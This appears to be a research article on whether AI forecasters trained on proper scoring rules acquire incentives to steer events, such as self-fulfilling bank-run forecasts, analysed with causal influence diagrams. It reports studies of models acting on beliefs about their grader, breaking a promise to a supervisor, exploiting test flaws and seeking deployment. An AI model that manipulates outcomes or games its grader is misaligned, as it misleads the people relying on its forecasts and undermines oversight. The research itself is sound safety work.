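# Shutdown and influence incentives in AI predictors trained on proper scoring rules

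## Predictors and how proper scoring rules grade them

A predictor is an AI system whose only output is forecasts, usually probabilities, in answer to queries. The operator is the person or body that reads the forecasts, decides what to do with them and can stop the system. AI safety researchers have discussed predictors since at least 2012, mostly under the older name "oracles", reasoning that an AI with no goals in the world should be safer than one that acts in it. But every forecast is graded in training, and a predictor can sometimes get a better grade by influencing events.

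A warning that a bank may fail is the classic example of a forecast that can change events. On 26 June 2008 Senator Charles Schumer of New York released a letter to federal regulators warning that IndyMac, a $32 billion bank in Pasadena, California, "could face a failure if prescriptive measures are not taken quickly" (quoted in Time's *IndyMac*). Depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days, and the regulator closed the bank on 11 July. The Office of Thrift Supervision, in *OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC* (2008), said the run was the immediate cause of the failure and the letter had caused the run. The letter's effect is less clear. Schumer replied, in The New York Sun's *Schumer Denies Remarks Caused IndyMac's Failure*, that it contained nothing the public did not already know. The regulator's own director agreed that the bank was already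 in trouble, and told reporters, in American Banker's *IndyMac Fails*, that nobody will ever know whether it would have failed without the run.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) imagined a cleaner case, in which a false rumour spreads in 1932 that a solvent bank is insolvent. So many depositors believe it and withdraw their money that the bank becomes insolvent within two days. Anyone who checked the rumour against the outcome would mark it correct, and Merton remarked that the prophet will cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along.

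Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers consult that number when they decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula for their reaction, the chance of a run is 10 percent if the AI publishes 10 percent, 60 percent if it publishes 60 percent, and 90 percent if it publishes 90 percent. All three forecasts are accurate, but depositors are much worse off with a 90 percent chance of a run than with a 10 percent chance.

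Suppose the newspaper's AI has learned to get a high score for accuracy, and its designers gave it no other aim. Does that score favour one of the three numbers over the others? If so, it might also favour other ways of making the world easier to predict, and it might even affect whether the predictor does better by staying in operation or by being switched off.

People have growing reason to act on what such systems forecast. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The human baseline dates from 2024, so the comparison requires some extrapolation. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from a live contest on the forecasting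 site Metaculus, where ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a margin well within chance. The margin had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

### Training a predictor

A training loss is a number that measures how badly a model did on an example. Training gradually adjusts the model's internal parameters to lower the loss. A score is the loss with the opposite sign, so training raises it. If the designers have left every other goal out of the system, the only goal it might still have is to lower the loss. This goal is its residual objective.

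Developers use such a grade in two main ways. In supervised learning, the model gives a probability for each question in a file of past questions, the loss compares that probability with the recorded outcome, and calculus gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward for each output, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, add that reinforcement learning can change the intermediate steps, such as the reasoning before a forecast, as well as the final number. Reinforcement learning is the natural choice when a developer sees only the result of the action taken. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of a message routed to one department, where the result shows whether that department was the right one but not which other department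 would have been right.

Forecasting models often learn by the second method even when the outcomes are already recorded. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained an openly available language model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions drawn from news events. One sample question was whether the Trump administration would announce an end or suspension of its 50 percent tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The model saw only articles published up to 15 January, while a separate system determined the answer from later articles without seeing the forecast. The model made eight attempts at each question, each time reasoning before it gave a probability. Each attempt received a score, and training made the attempts that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

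The model was trained with reinforcement learning, but the news had already happened when it made its forecast, so no forecast could alter the outcome used to grade it. Reinforcement learning has a poor reputation in discussions of safe predictors because a reward can depend on what an output brings about in the world. If a company had published the forecasts, waited for events and then trained on the results, the forecasts might have influenced the outcomes under either reinforcement or supervised learning. The choice of method matters less than whether the forecast can still affect the graded event. For this reason, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds its proposed Scientist AI on a fixed dataset.

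### Rules that make honesty the best policy

The grade itself needs some care. A scoring rule takes a probability forecast and the outcome and returns a number. Write q for the probability that the forecaster really believes, p for the probability that the forecaster reports, and S(p, q) for the score that the forecaster should expect, on average, from reporting p while believing q. The rule is strictly proper if

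S(q, q) > S(p, q) for every report p other than q.

Under such a rule, a predictor gets its best expected score only by reporting its true belief. The standard reference, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), treats higher scores as better. Much of the recent literature treats lower scores as better, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out, so readers need to check which convention each paper uses.

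Two proper scoring rules are the most used in practice. The logarithmic rule, which goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. The quadratic rule gives twice that probability, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. It is a rescaled version of the score Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, and for a yes-or-no question it equals 1 minus twice the squared error.

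Take a forecaster who believes that a bank has a 0.7 chance of failing. If she reports 0.7, the quadratic rule gives her 2 × 0.7 − (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.82 should the bank fail, and 2 × 0.3 − 0.58 = 0.02 should it survive. She expects the first result with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, which averages to 0.58. Her expected log score is 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3, or about −0.611. Other reports do worse:

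| Reported probability | Expected log score | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | −0.632 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | −0.639 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | minus infinity | 0.40 |

Both columns peak at 0.7, but the two rules penalize overconfidence differently. A report of 1.0 lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.18 points under the quadratic rule, whereas under the log rule its expected loss is infinite if there is any chance of being wrong.

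Many natural-looking scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the score is the probability that the forecast assigned to what happened. If a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.7, reporting p scores 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 1. An honest report of 0.7 scores 0.58 on average, while a report of 1 scores 0.70. A common training reward gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model samples its answer from its own probabilities, its average reward is this same improper score, so *Narrow Decision Models* predicts that models trained on right-or-wrong rewards will be overconfident. The paper also describes a fix, which is to subtract from the reward the probability that the model gave to the sampled answer. The average parameter update is then half the update from minimizing the Brier loss directly. Reinforcement learning and supervised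 learning can therefore have the same honest optimum, though supervised learning avoids the noise of sampling.

Most language models are first trained with the log rule. In this first and longest phase of training, a model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that followed. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this loss, called the cross-entropy loss, is the log score with the sign reversed.

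A strictly proper rule determines which forecasts are optimal, but a real training run stops short of that optimum. Turtel and colleagues trained their model separately under five strictly proper rules, holding everything else constant, and the resulting forecasters differed somewhat. On 965 held-out questions, the untrained model's average squared error was 0.186. Training with the log rule or the Brier rule reduced it to about 0.165, while a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 0.5 reduced it only to 0.173. The log-trained model's probabilities also matched observed frequencies most closely. The main comparison used a single training run for each rule, so the small gaps may be noise, but every trained model had lower error than the untrained one.

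### What an honest forecast earns

Every strictly proper rule comes from a single curve. Gneiting and Raftery, tightening earlier results by John McCarthy and Leonard Savage, prove this under mild technical conditions, and for a yes-or-no question the idea fits on a graph. Put the probability of the event on the horizontal axis and draw a strictly convex function G, a curve that bends upward so that a straight line touching it at one point runs below it everywhere else. A forecaster who reports p selects the line that touches the curve at p. Her expected score is the height of that line at her true belief q:

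S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p),

where G′(p) is the slope of the curve at p. All the touching lines pass below the curve at q except the one that touches it there. So the best choice is to report q, and the height she then reaches is G(q).

For the quadratic rule, G(q) = q² + (1 − q)². At a report of 0.9, the curve has a value of 0.82 and a slope of 1.6. From that point, the tangent line falls by 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 as we move back to a belief of 0.7, which gives 0.50, the value in the table. Conversely, any strictly convex curve yields a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many such rules.

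G(q), the expected score of an honest forecast, varies from question to question. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster expects 0.50 on a coin flip, where q = 0.5. She expects 0.82 when the event has a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, since she can be as confident that it won't happen as that it will. At certainty she gets 1. (Gneiting and Raftery subtract 1 from the rule, which changes these figures to −0.50, −0.18 and 0 but has no other effect.) The log rule has the same shape, with about −0.69 for the coin flip and −0.33 at 0.9. Some proper rules have their lowest expected score at a probability other than 0.5, but a strictly convex G is always highest at q = 0 or q = 1, where the outcome is certain.

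This difference does not reflect skill, since a forecaster who scores 0.50 on coin flips is doing as well as anyone can. Meteorologists face the same problem because weather is more predictable in some places and seasons than in others, and Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing raw scores across them. A forecaster in a desert will outscore an equally good one on a stormy coast.

A proper scoring rule can also reward one outcome over another, regardless of the forecast. Suppose the operator adds one point to the score whenever the bank fails. The rule is still strictly proper, because a forecaster who cannot affect the bank has the same chance of getting the extra point whatever she reports. Propriety guarantees that an honest report gets the best expected score for a given q, but it doesn't limit how much higher that score could be with a different q.

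The honesty result still depends on one assumption, that the report does not change the outcome. Merton contrasted Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict, with the bank that the rumour helped to bring down. The inequality S(q, q) > S(p, q) applies only to cases like the comet, because it holds q fixed and varies only p. For the newspaper's AI, the probability of a run depends on the report, so comparing two reports also means comparing two values of q, which the inequality does not cover. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the report with the best expected score then generally differs from what the forecaster believes. Whether a predictor's loss can reward it for influencing events, for staying in operation or for being switched off depends on how reports are scored when they affect the outcome.

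## Whether a training loss is a goal the predictor pursues

Developers use a quadratic score to train the newspaper's AI, but the trained model may not pursue a high score. So even if it could raise its expected score from 0.52 to 0.82 by publishing a 90 percent chance of a bank run instead of 60 percent, it wouldn't necessarily do so.

People use the word "goal" for three things. The training loss is a formula that developers use to train the model. The system's own goal, if it has one, is whatever the finished model steers toward when it chooses an answer. An ascribed goal is one that an observer attributes to the model because doing so helps predict its behaviour. For example, a chess program might be trained only to imitate grandmasters' recorded games. Its loss measured how well it guessed the next move, and perhaps no part of it works out how to win. An opponent would still benefit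 from treating it as a player who wants to win.

### The argument in five premises

The case for a residual objective starts from the loss and ends with a goal of the system's own. Bengio and colleagues state a version of it as an objection to their own design: a capable system that learns by minimizing prediction error might learn to influence the world it is meant to model. The full argument has five premises:

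1. Training selects for a good score.
2. The score depends on what happens in the world.
3. The predictor's answers affect what happens.
4. The trained predictor represents that effect.
5. It chooses its answers in light of the effect, so as to score well.

If all five conditions hold, a system with no other goal will steer events toward the outcomes that give it the best score. The worst case given in *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) is that dead people are much easier to predict than living ones.

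Training selects for a high score, but also for anything that went along with a high score in the training data. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Likewise, a predictor that makes excellent forecasts on its training questions may or may not have learned to aim at the score.

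Whether a predictor can affect its score by influencing events depends on how it is trained. When it is trained on past outcomes, those outcomes are already fixed, and *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) treats this as the normal case in supervised learning. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a deployed model's predictions change the environment, the changed environment produces new data, and developers use those data to train the next model. After a few rounds, the training data include some outcomes that earlier predictions helped bring about. Even then, the current model can't improve its score by influencing events, because its developers finished collecting the data used to score it before it made its predictions.

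The premise that forecasts affect outcomes is well supported whenever the forecasts concern people. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives the examples of economic forecasts that move market prices and election forecasts that change turnout. It also cites Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts. An operator could avoid these effects by asking only about events that forecasts can't influence, such as the paths of comets, but would then lose most of the benefit of having a predictor, because people use predictions to change outcomes, as when they predict disease in order to cure it.

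A predictor might still be unaware of its own influence. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe a system that accurately models the world, including the machine it runs on, but never connects that machine with the forecast it is making. They doubt that anyone could reliably produce such ignorance. Developers would have to remove every hint from the training data, and the fact that machines can make predictions might be enough of a hint. A predictor that did not understand how depositors respond to a published warning would also predict bank runs poorly. Current models also pick up a good deal about their own situation. Højmark and colleagues cite the AI company Anthropic's report that a monitor reading the internal activity of its Claude Opus 4.8 model found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes.

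The system that Bengio and colleagues propose could predict what would follow if a given forecast were published, and they do not try to hide the system's influence from it. They deny that it would choose its forecast in order to influence what follows, so they dispute only the argument's fifth premise.

### From selection to pursuit

*Optimisation* (2026), an online essay, distinguishes two ways that something can come to achieve an outcome reliably. Its behaviour may be guided by predictions about how to achieve the outcome, or some process may have selected the behaviour because it achieved the outcome. A moth that looks like bark hides well because of selection, without planning to hide. Training certainly selects behaviour that scores well, but the argument for a residual objective requires a predictor that is guided by predictions about its score.

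Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, made an influential case against inferring that a system pursues the loss or reward it was trained on. For example, a trainer might press a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the rubbish going in, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. In Turner's phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". It doesn't automatically produce thoughts about reward, because such thoughts didn't lead to the press. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize it, and it even has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish.

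Turner argues that agents selected for getting a lot of reward need not want reward. He compares this to evolution, which selected creatures that left many descendants but produced people who mostly want other things. He extends the argument to loss signals, so it also applies to predictors. Training a predictor to have low loss on bank failures would strengthen whatever computations help it interpret balance sheets and anticipate what depositors will do, and none of those computations need refer to the loss.

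In a note added in September 2023, Turner limited this objection to reinforcement learning methods that directly strengthen successful behaviour, without a model of what each action will lead to. Critics had pointed out that some systems plan by searching for the action with the highest reward, so reward is clearly their target. Another limit is that language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that it can strengthen. Turner has since cited this as one reason he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

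Turner's argument has a more important gap for predictors, because it is about systems that value the reward signal itself and would choose reward over finishing the task. A predictor could be indifferent to its loss and still aim to be right, and that aim could also favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Turner expects trained systems to pursue things that correlated with reward in training, and few things correlate with low loss as closely as being right.

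### A useful fiction

The argument may not need a goal inside the system. Everitt and colleagues call an agent's utility "a kind of fiction". In the simplest case, developers freeze the model's parameters before they deploy it, and it receives no reward after that. Everitt and colleagues argue that the model still acts as if it were optimizing the reward it had in training, so an analyst can use the fictional reward to predict what it will do. This is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as an agent with beliefs and goals if that predicts its behaviour well.

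The fiction that a predictor pursues a goal has to match how the predictor was trained. According to Everitt and colleagues, a model trained by ordinary supervised learning keeps acting as if its answers had no effect on the outcome, even if they do after deployment. They find an incentive to influence events only when the model is graded on events that follow its forecast, as when a trusted prediction of a company's collapse drives it into bankruptcy. The intentional stance therefore supports the five-premise argument if the predictor was graded in training on outcomes it could influence, but counts against the argument if the predictor learned only from past questions.

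Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measure of it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their examples is a mouse wandering through a grid that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so watching the mouse can't show whether it is looking for any. Similarly, a predictor that answers questions about settled events can't influence those events, so "it reports what it believes" and "it maximizes its score" describe its answers equally well.

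### What past data leave open

Rubi and Johannes base an argument about training on this point. They call a predictor consequence-blind if it answers as though its answers had no effect on the world, and consequence-aware if it takes that effect into account.

The probability of an event once people have read the forecast p is q(p). A consequence-blind predictor treats q as fixed and reports the p with the highest expected score S(p, q), which under a strictly proper rule is q itself. A consequence-aware predictor that maximizes its score reports the p with the highest S(p, q(p)). In historical data, nobody read the forecast before the event, so q(p) is the same for every p and both predictors give the same answer. They therefore have the same loss on every historical example, and developers can't distinguish them by adding more examples or testing on held-out ones.

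After deployment, a predictor that maximizes its score can behave differently from one that just reports the probability it believes. Rubi and Johannes imagine a question on which a forecast of either 80 percent or 30 percent would prove accurate once published. Under the quadratic rule, the first earns 0.68 on average and the second 0.58, so the predictor that maximizes its score prefers 80 percent. The other predictor they describe knows that its forecast influences the outcome, but it has no preference between the two forecasts because both are honest.

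| Type of predictor | Settled event | Event for which 80 and 30 percent would both prove accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence-blind | Reports its belief | Reports what it would expect if its forecast had no effect |
| Consequence-aware, reports its belief | Reports its belief | Reports 80 or 30, with no preference |
| Consequence-aware, maximizes its score | Reports its belief | Prefers 80 to 30 |

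Only the score-maximizer chooses a forecast for its effects. The honest but aware predictor still affects the outcome through whichever number it reports. The blind predictor may be wrong because it ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* likewise argues that, for AI systems in general, very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

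Rubi and Johannes think training is unlikely to produce full consequence-blindness by default, and they know of no way to train for it. They are more hopeful about honesty. Any good predictor has to calculate probabilities, but a score-maximizer must also calculate which report would score best, and on historical data that extra calculation never improves the score. Training may find honest policies more easily because they are simpler.

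*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by contrast, argues that a model facing many kinds of task may do better with one general aim, such as getting reward, than with a separate habit for each task, and that the single aim may take fewer parameters to represent. But this argument concerns agents in varied reinforcement learning environments. A system that only makes forecasts, all in the same form, can manage with one habit, honest reporting, so simplicity probably favours honesty in its case. It is much less clear what to expect of a general-purpose model that makes forecasts among many other things.

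Developers could tell the predictors apart by publishing their forecasts on live questions and comparing the scores. But the score-maximizer would tend to score higher, so developers who kept the predictor with the better score would tend to keep the one that manipulates events.

### Four routes to using influence

In ordinary training, the gradient measures how the loss would change if the forecast were different and the outcome stayed the same. It doesn't measure how a different forecast would have changed the outcome. Hudson lists four ways a predictor might still come to exploit its influence on outcomes.

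One way a model could pursue its score is through search, by considering several possible forecasts, estimating the score each would earn once published, and giving the one with the best estimate. Developers could build this in, or the model could learn it. The forecaster that Turtel and colleagues trained already reasons before it gives a number, so it could make such a comparison, although doing so would not have improved its score on its settled questions.

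Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, ran the most relevant recent experiment. They tested whether a model's behaviour follows its beliefs about what a grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewarded one style of Python code while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred a different style. The other set swapped the two preferences. If a model is trying to please its grader, the two copies should write in different styles, each using the one the grader rewards in its documents.

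The researchers repeated this on successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small. In a test of honesty, the late version had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool. Whether it kept the promise depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a version of GPT-OSS-120B that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. On one coding feature, the trained version's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

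So reinforcement learning can make a model's choices depend on its beliefs about its grade, which is a large part of what the fifth premise requires. But these were coding and honesty tests, and the models could satisfy the grader without changing events in the outside world. There is also some dispute about how to describe this behaviour. A critic quoted in the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* says that Anthropic's Opus model tries hard to appear successful even after agreeing that its users dislike this, which looks more like an urge than the pursuit of a goal. That may be right about Opus, but it doesn't explain the o3 result, because a fixed urge would show up equally in both copies.

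Hudson's next route is selection by something other than gradient descent. In population-based training, developers run many copies of a model and keep the ones that perform best. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed in 2020 that this can reveal incentives that gradient descent had left hidden. Customers who keep only the forecaster with the best record have a similar effect. *The behavioral selection model* adds that human decisions also select models, because AI companies test them, decide whether to release them and adjust the training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a possible result, a model that aims to be deployed even if that means getting less reward.

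Some of the conditions for this already exist in forecasting. The Metaculus contest that Wilson reported scored bots on events that happened after their forecasts. But a contest entry probably has little effect on the event, and choosing one model out of sixteen supplies at most four bits of information, which is very little to build a strategy from. Many rounds of selection among widely read forecasters would be more worrying. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by letting developers compare saved versions of their predictor only on fixed data, never by their errors after deployment.

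A predictor trained only on historical data might also generalize badly and use its influence once it has some. How it handles a new kind of question may depend on what it was before forecasting training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that language models first learn to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, a forecaster built from a language model may do what its character would do. For instance, a forecaster with the character of a conscientious adviser might understate the chance of a bank run to avoid a panic. It would be influencing events because its designers had failed to leave out every other goal, not because doing so improved its score. Bengio and colleagues would not start their predictor from an existing language model, though they see some value in experiments that do.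 The persona evidence does not test whether a forecaster trained on past questions would exploit its influence to score better.

The last possibility Hudson raises is that developers might build powerful predictors without gradients, in which case arguments about what gradients favour would not apply. The recent experiments offer little evidence on this, since GPT-OSS-120B, o3 and the other models tested all learned by gradient descent. But a small version of the problem arises whenever a developer rewrites a forecasting bot's instructions after each round of questions and keeps the wording that scored best. If the bot's forecasts can affect the events it predicts, the developer may unintentionally select for influence.

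## Reading a predictor's incentives from a causal diagram

A predictor's incentive to influence events depends on whether its forecast affects the outcome and whether that outcome affects its score. A causal influence diagram shows these causal links, and an analyst can often use it to rule out such an incentive without knowing any of the probabilities.

Decision analysts devised influence diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them instead to predict what a machine learning system will do once developers have trained it toward some objective. The diagrams have three kinds of node:

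- A decision node (a square) is something the system chooses.
- A utility node (a diamond) is a quantity the system tries to maximize.
- A chance node (a circle) is anything else that matters, such as the weather or people's opinions.

An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision node, usually drawn as a dotted line, is an information link. It means that the system knows the value of the node where the arrow starts when it makes the decision. The arrows never form a loop. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies the method to the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

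### Two diagrams of a bank forecast

Suppose a predictor gives the probability of a run on a bank, and each query contains the bank's accounts. The predictor's answer is the decision node and its score is the utility node. The bank's condition, the query and the outcome (run or no run) are chance nodes. The table lists every arrow for two cases: an archived question, as in ordinary supervised learning, and a forecast that depositors read before the outcome occurs.

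| Arrow | Reason for drawing it | Archived question | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's condition → query | The accounts reflect the bank's health | Yes | Yes |
| Bank's condition → outcome | Weak banks suffer more runs | Yes | Yes |
| Query → answer (dotted) | The predictor reads the query before it answers | Yes | Yes |
| Query → score | The query determines which event counts | Yes | Yes |
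| Answer → score | The scoring rule grades the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome → score | The scoring rule compares the answer with what happened | Yes | Yes |
| Answer → outcome | Depositors react to the forecast | No | Yes |

In their 2019 comparison of safety proposals, Everitt and colleagues drew a simpler diagram for each case, with only a question, an answer, a state of the world and a reward. The extra node for the bank's condition shows why the accounts help to predict a run. The important difference between the two cases is the last arrow.

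### Value of control and the instrumental control incentive

A variable has positive value of control if the system's maximum expected utility would be higher if it could also choose the rule that determines the variable from its causes. The outcome has value of control in both diagrams. If a run has a 50 percent chance, an honest forecast scores 0.50 on average under the quadratic rule, but a predictor that could make the run certain, or prevent it, would score 1.

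Value of control is a poor guide to behaviour because it covers things the system cannot bring about. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, even if no move could make that happen.

The instrumental control incentive counts only the control that a system can exercise through its decision. In words, there is such an incentive on a variable X if the decision makes a difference to utility by way of X. The formal definition isolates that route with a thought experiment:

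1. Take an optimal policy, meaning a rule for choosing decisions that gives the highest expected utility, and note the utility it expects.
2. Imagine that the system had made some other decision, d, and note only the value that X would then have had.
3. Return to the original decision, force X to have the value from step 2, and work out the expected utility again.

If the expected utility changes, and this holds for every optimal policy, the system has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, the condition is

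E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where X_d is the value X would have had under decision d, and both averages take into account what the system knew when it decided. U(X_d) is a nested counterfactual, one hypothetical inside another. Carey and colleagues illustrate it with a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online, which can affect test results both directly and by reducing attendance. The nested counterfactual is the test result if the lecture stayed offline but students attended as if it were online. Any change in the result is then due to attendance alone.

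Suppose the newspaper's AI must publish either 60 or 90 percent, and that either forecast would prove accurate. Publishing 90 percent earns the higher expected score, 0.82. The test for an incentive to influence the outcome assumes that depositors react as if they had read 60 percent, while the scoring rule still grades a forecast of 90. The expected score falls to 0.34, so the incentive exists. If the question came from an archive, the same test would leave the score unchanged, because no forecast could have altered what depositors did.

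### The path criterion

You can rule out an incentive without doing this calculation. *Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when the arrows lead from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one way of filling in the diagram's probabilities produces the incentive.

An incentive to influence X requires a path from the decision through X to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to X, X has the same value whatever the system decides, so step 3 of the thought experiment changes nothing. If no path leads from X to a utility node, forcing X to a new value doesn't affect utility. To prove the converse, suppose every node on the path copies the node before it and all other nodes have no effect. A system that chooses between 0 and 1 will then choose 1, and forcing X to 0 will lower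 its utility.

In the archived case, the only arrow from the answer goes directly to the score. The predictor can change its score by giving a different answer but not by changing the outcome, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on the outcome. In the published case, a path runs from the answer through the outcome to the score, so the diagram does admit this incentive. Counterfactual oracles, discussed later, are designed to break this path.

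More detailed diagrams can reveal other targets. If we add a node for depositors' confidence between the answer and the outcome, it lies on the path too, so the predictor may score better by frightening or reassuring depositors. No path leads from the answer to the bank's condition, so the diagram rules out an incentive to influence it. That would change if a run this month weakened the bank and the same predictor's score also depended on next month's outcome. *MONA* (2025) uses the criterion to analyse systems that act repeatedly. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, whereas the paper's training method rewards each action separately, which limits the incentive to the action's immediate results.

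### What a path leaves open

A path shows only that an incentive is possible. If the depositors in the second diagram all ignore the newspaper, there is no incentive despite the path. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) accept that graphs can overestimate incentives for this reason, but they think it likely that almost any choice of probabilities would produce an incentive where the graph permits one. If so, the more serious limitation is that the diagram doesn't show how large the incentive is. The same diagram applies whether influence would improve the score a lot or hardly at all. Under the quadratic rule, raising the chance of a run from 60 to 90 percent adds 0.30 to the expected score of an accurate forecast, while raising it from 50 to 50.1 percent adds two millionths of a point.

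The diagram also doesn't show which outcome the predictor would push toward. Under the quadratic rule, accurate forecasts of a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance of a bank run both earn 0.82 on average, though the bank will probably survive in the first case and probably suffer a run in the second. Even the definition requires only that the two expected utilities differ. We need the scoring rule and a numerical account of how people react to find out which outcome a score favours.

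The criterion is also reliable only if the diagram has the right arrows. Everitt and colleagues say that a path should lead from one node to another if and only if changing the first from outside could affect the second. Modellers can easily miss such an effect. For example, someone who knew only the rules of *Super Mario World* would leave out the arrow from the player's moves to the reward process itself. The right sequence of moves can make the console run arbitrary code, which in principle would let an agent rewrite its own reward.

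Some errors are harder to see because every arrow seems right. *Agent Incentives* proposes a content recommender that is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user, instead of for actual clicks. No path then leads from the recommended posts through the user's changed opinions to the reward. But *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers commonly train such user models on past behaviour, which already includes the effects of posts on opinions. If posts changed people differently, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the recommender's choices. *Agent Incentives* does specify that the model must predict what the user would click if their opinions were unchanged, but the diagram looks the same whether or not the model does this. *Discovering Agents* concludes that the criterion is reliable only if the rule behind each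 non-decision node would stay the same when the rules behind other nodes changed.

This problem can arise for predictors in actor-critic training, a common form of reinforcement learning. An actor makes choices, and a critic learns to estimate the reward each choice will bring. The actor learns to make the choices that the critic rates highly. Suppose a developer trains a forecaster as the actor, using published forecasts. The critic's rating depends on the forecast but not on the outcome that follows, so no path leads from the forecast through the outcome to the rating. But the critic learned its ratings from what happened after earlier forecasts. If publishing 90 percent tends to cause a run and earn a high score, the critic will rate that forecast highly and the forecaster will learn to give it.

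Kenton and colleagues credit the general puzzle about actor-critic systems to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. They suggest a coarser diagram that treats actor and critic as one agent maximizing the true reward, and the missing path appears in this diagram. They did not show that the coarser diagram was legitimate. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove that, in the one-step case, the coarser model correctly reproduces the detailed model's behaviour, including when someone intervenes on its parts. An analyst should therefore try more than one level of detail before concluding that a predictor has no incentive.

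### When an answer is a decision

Because the criterion is about optimal policies, drawing the answer as a square assumes that the predictor accounts for its influence and chooses whichever answer scores best. These are the most disputed premises in the argument for a residual objective. *Understanding Agent Incentives* admits that perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but defends assuming it, as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach.

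Kenton and colleagues propose a test for whether a node should be drawn as a square, the symbol for a decision. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

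In one worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75 percent of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. Trying to go right therefore finds the cheese 70 percent of the time, and trying to go left finds it 30 percent of the time. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left. It also switches if the ice changes so that it usually slides the wrong way. These responses are evidence that the mouse chooses a direction in order to get cheese.

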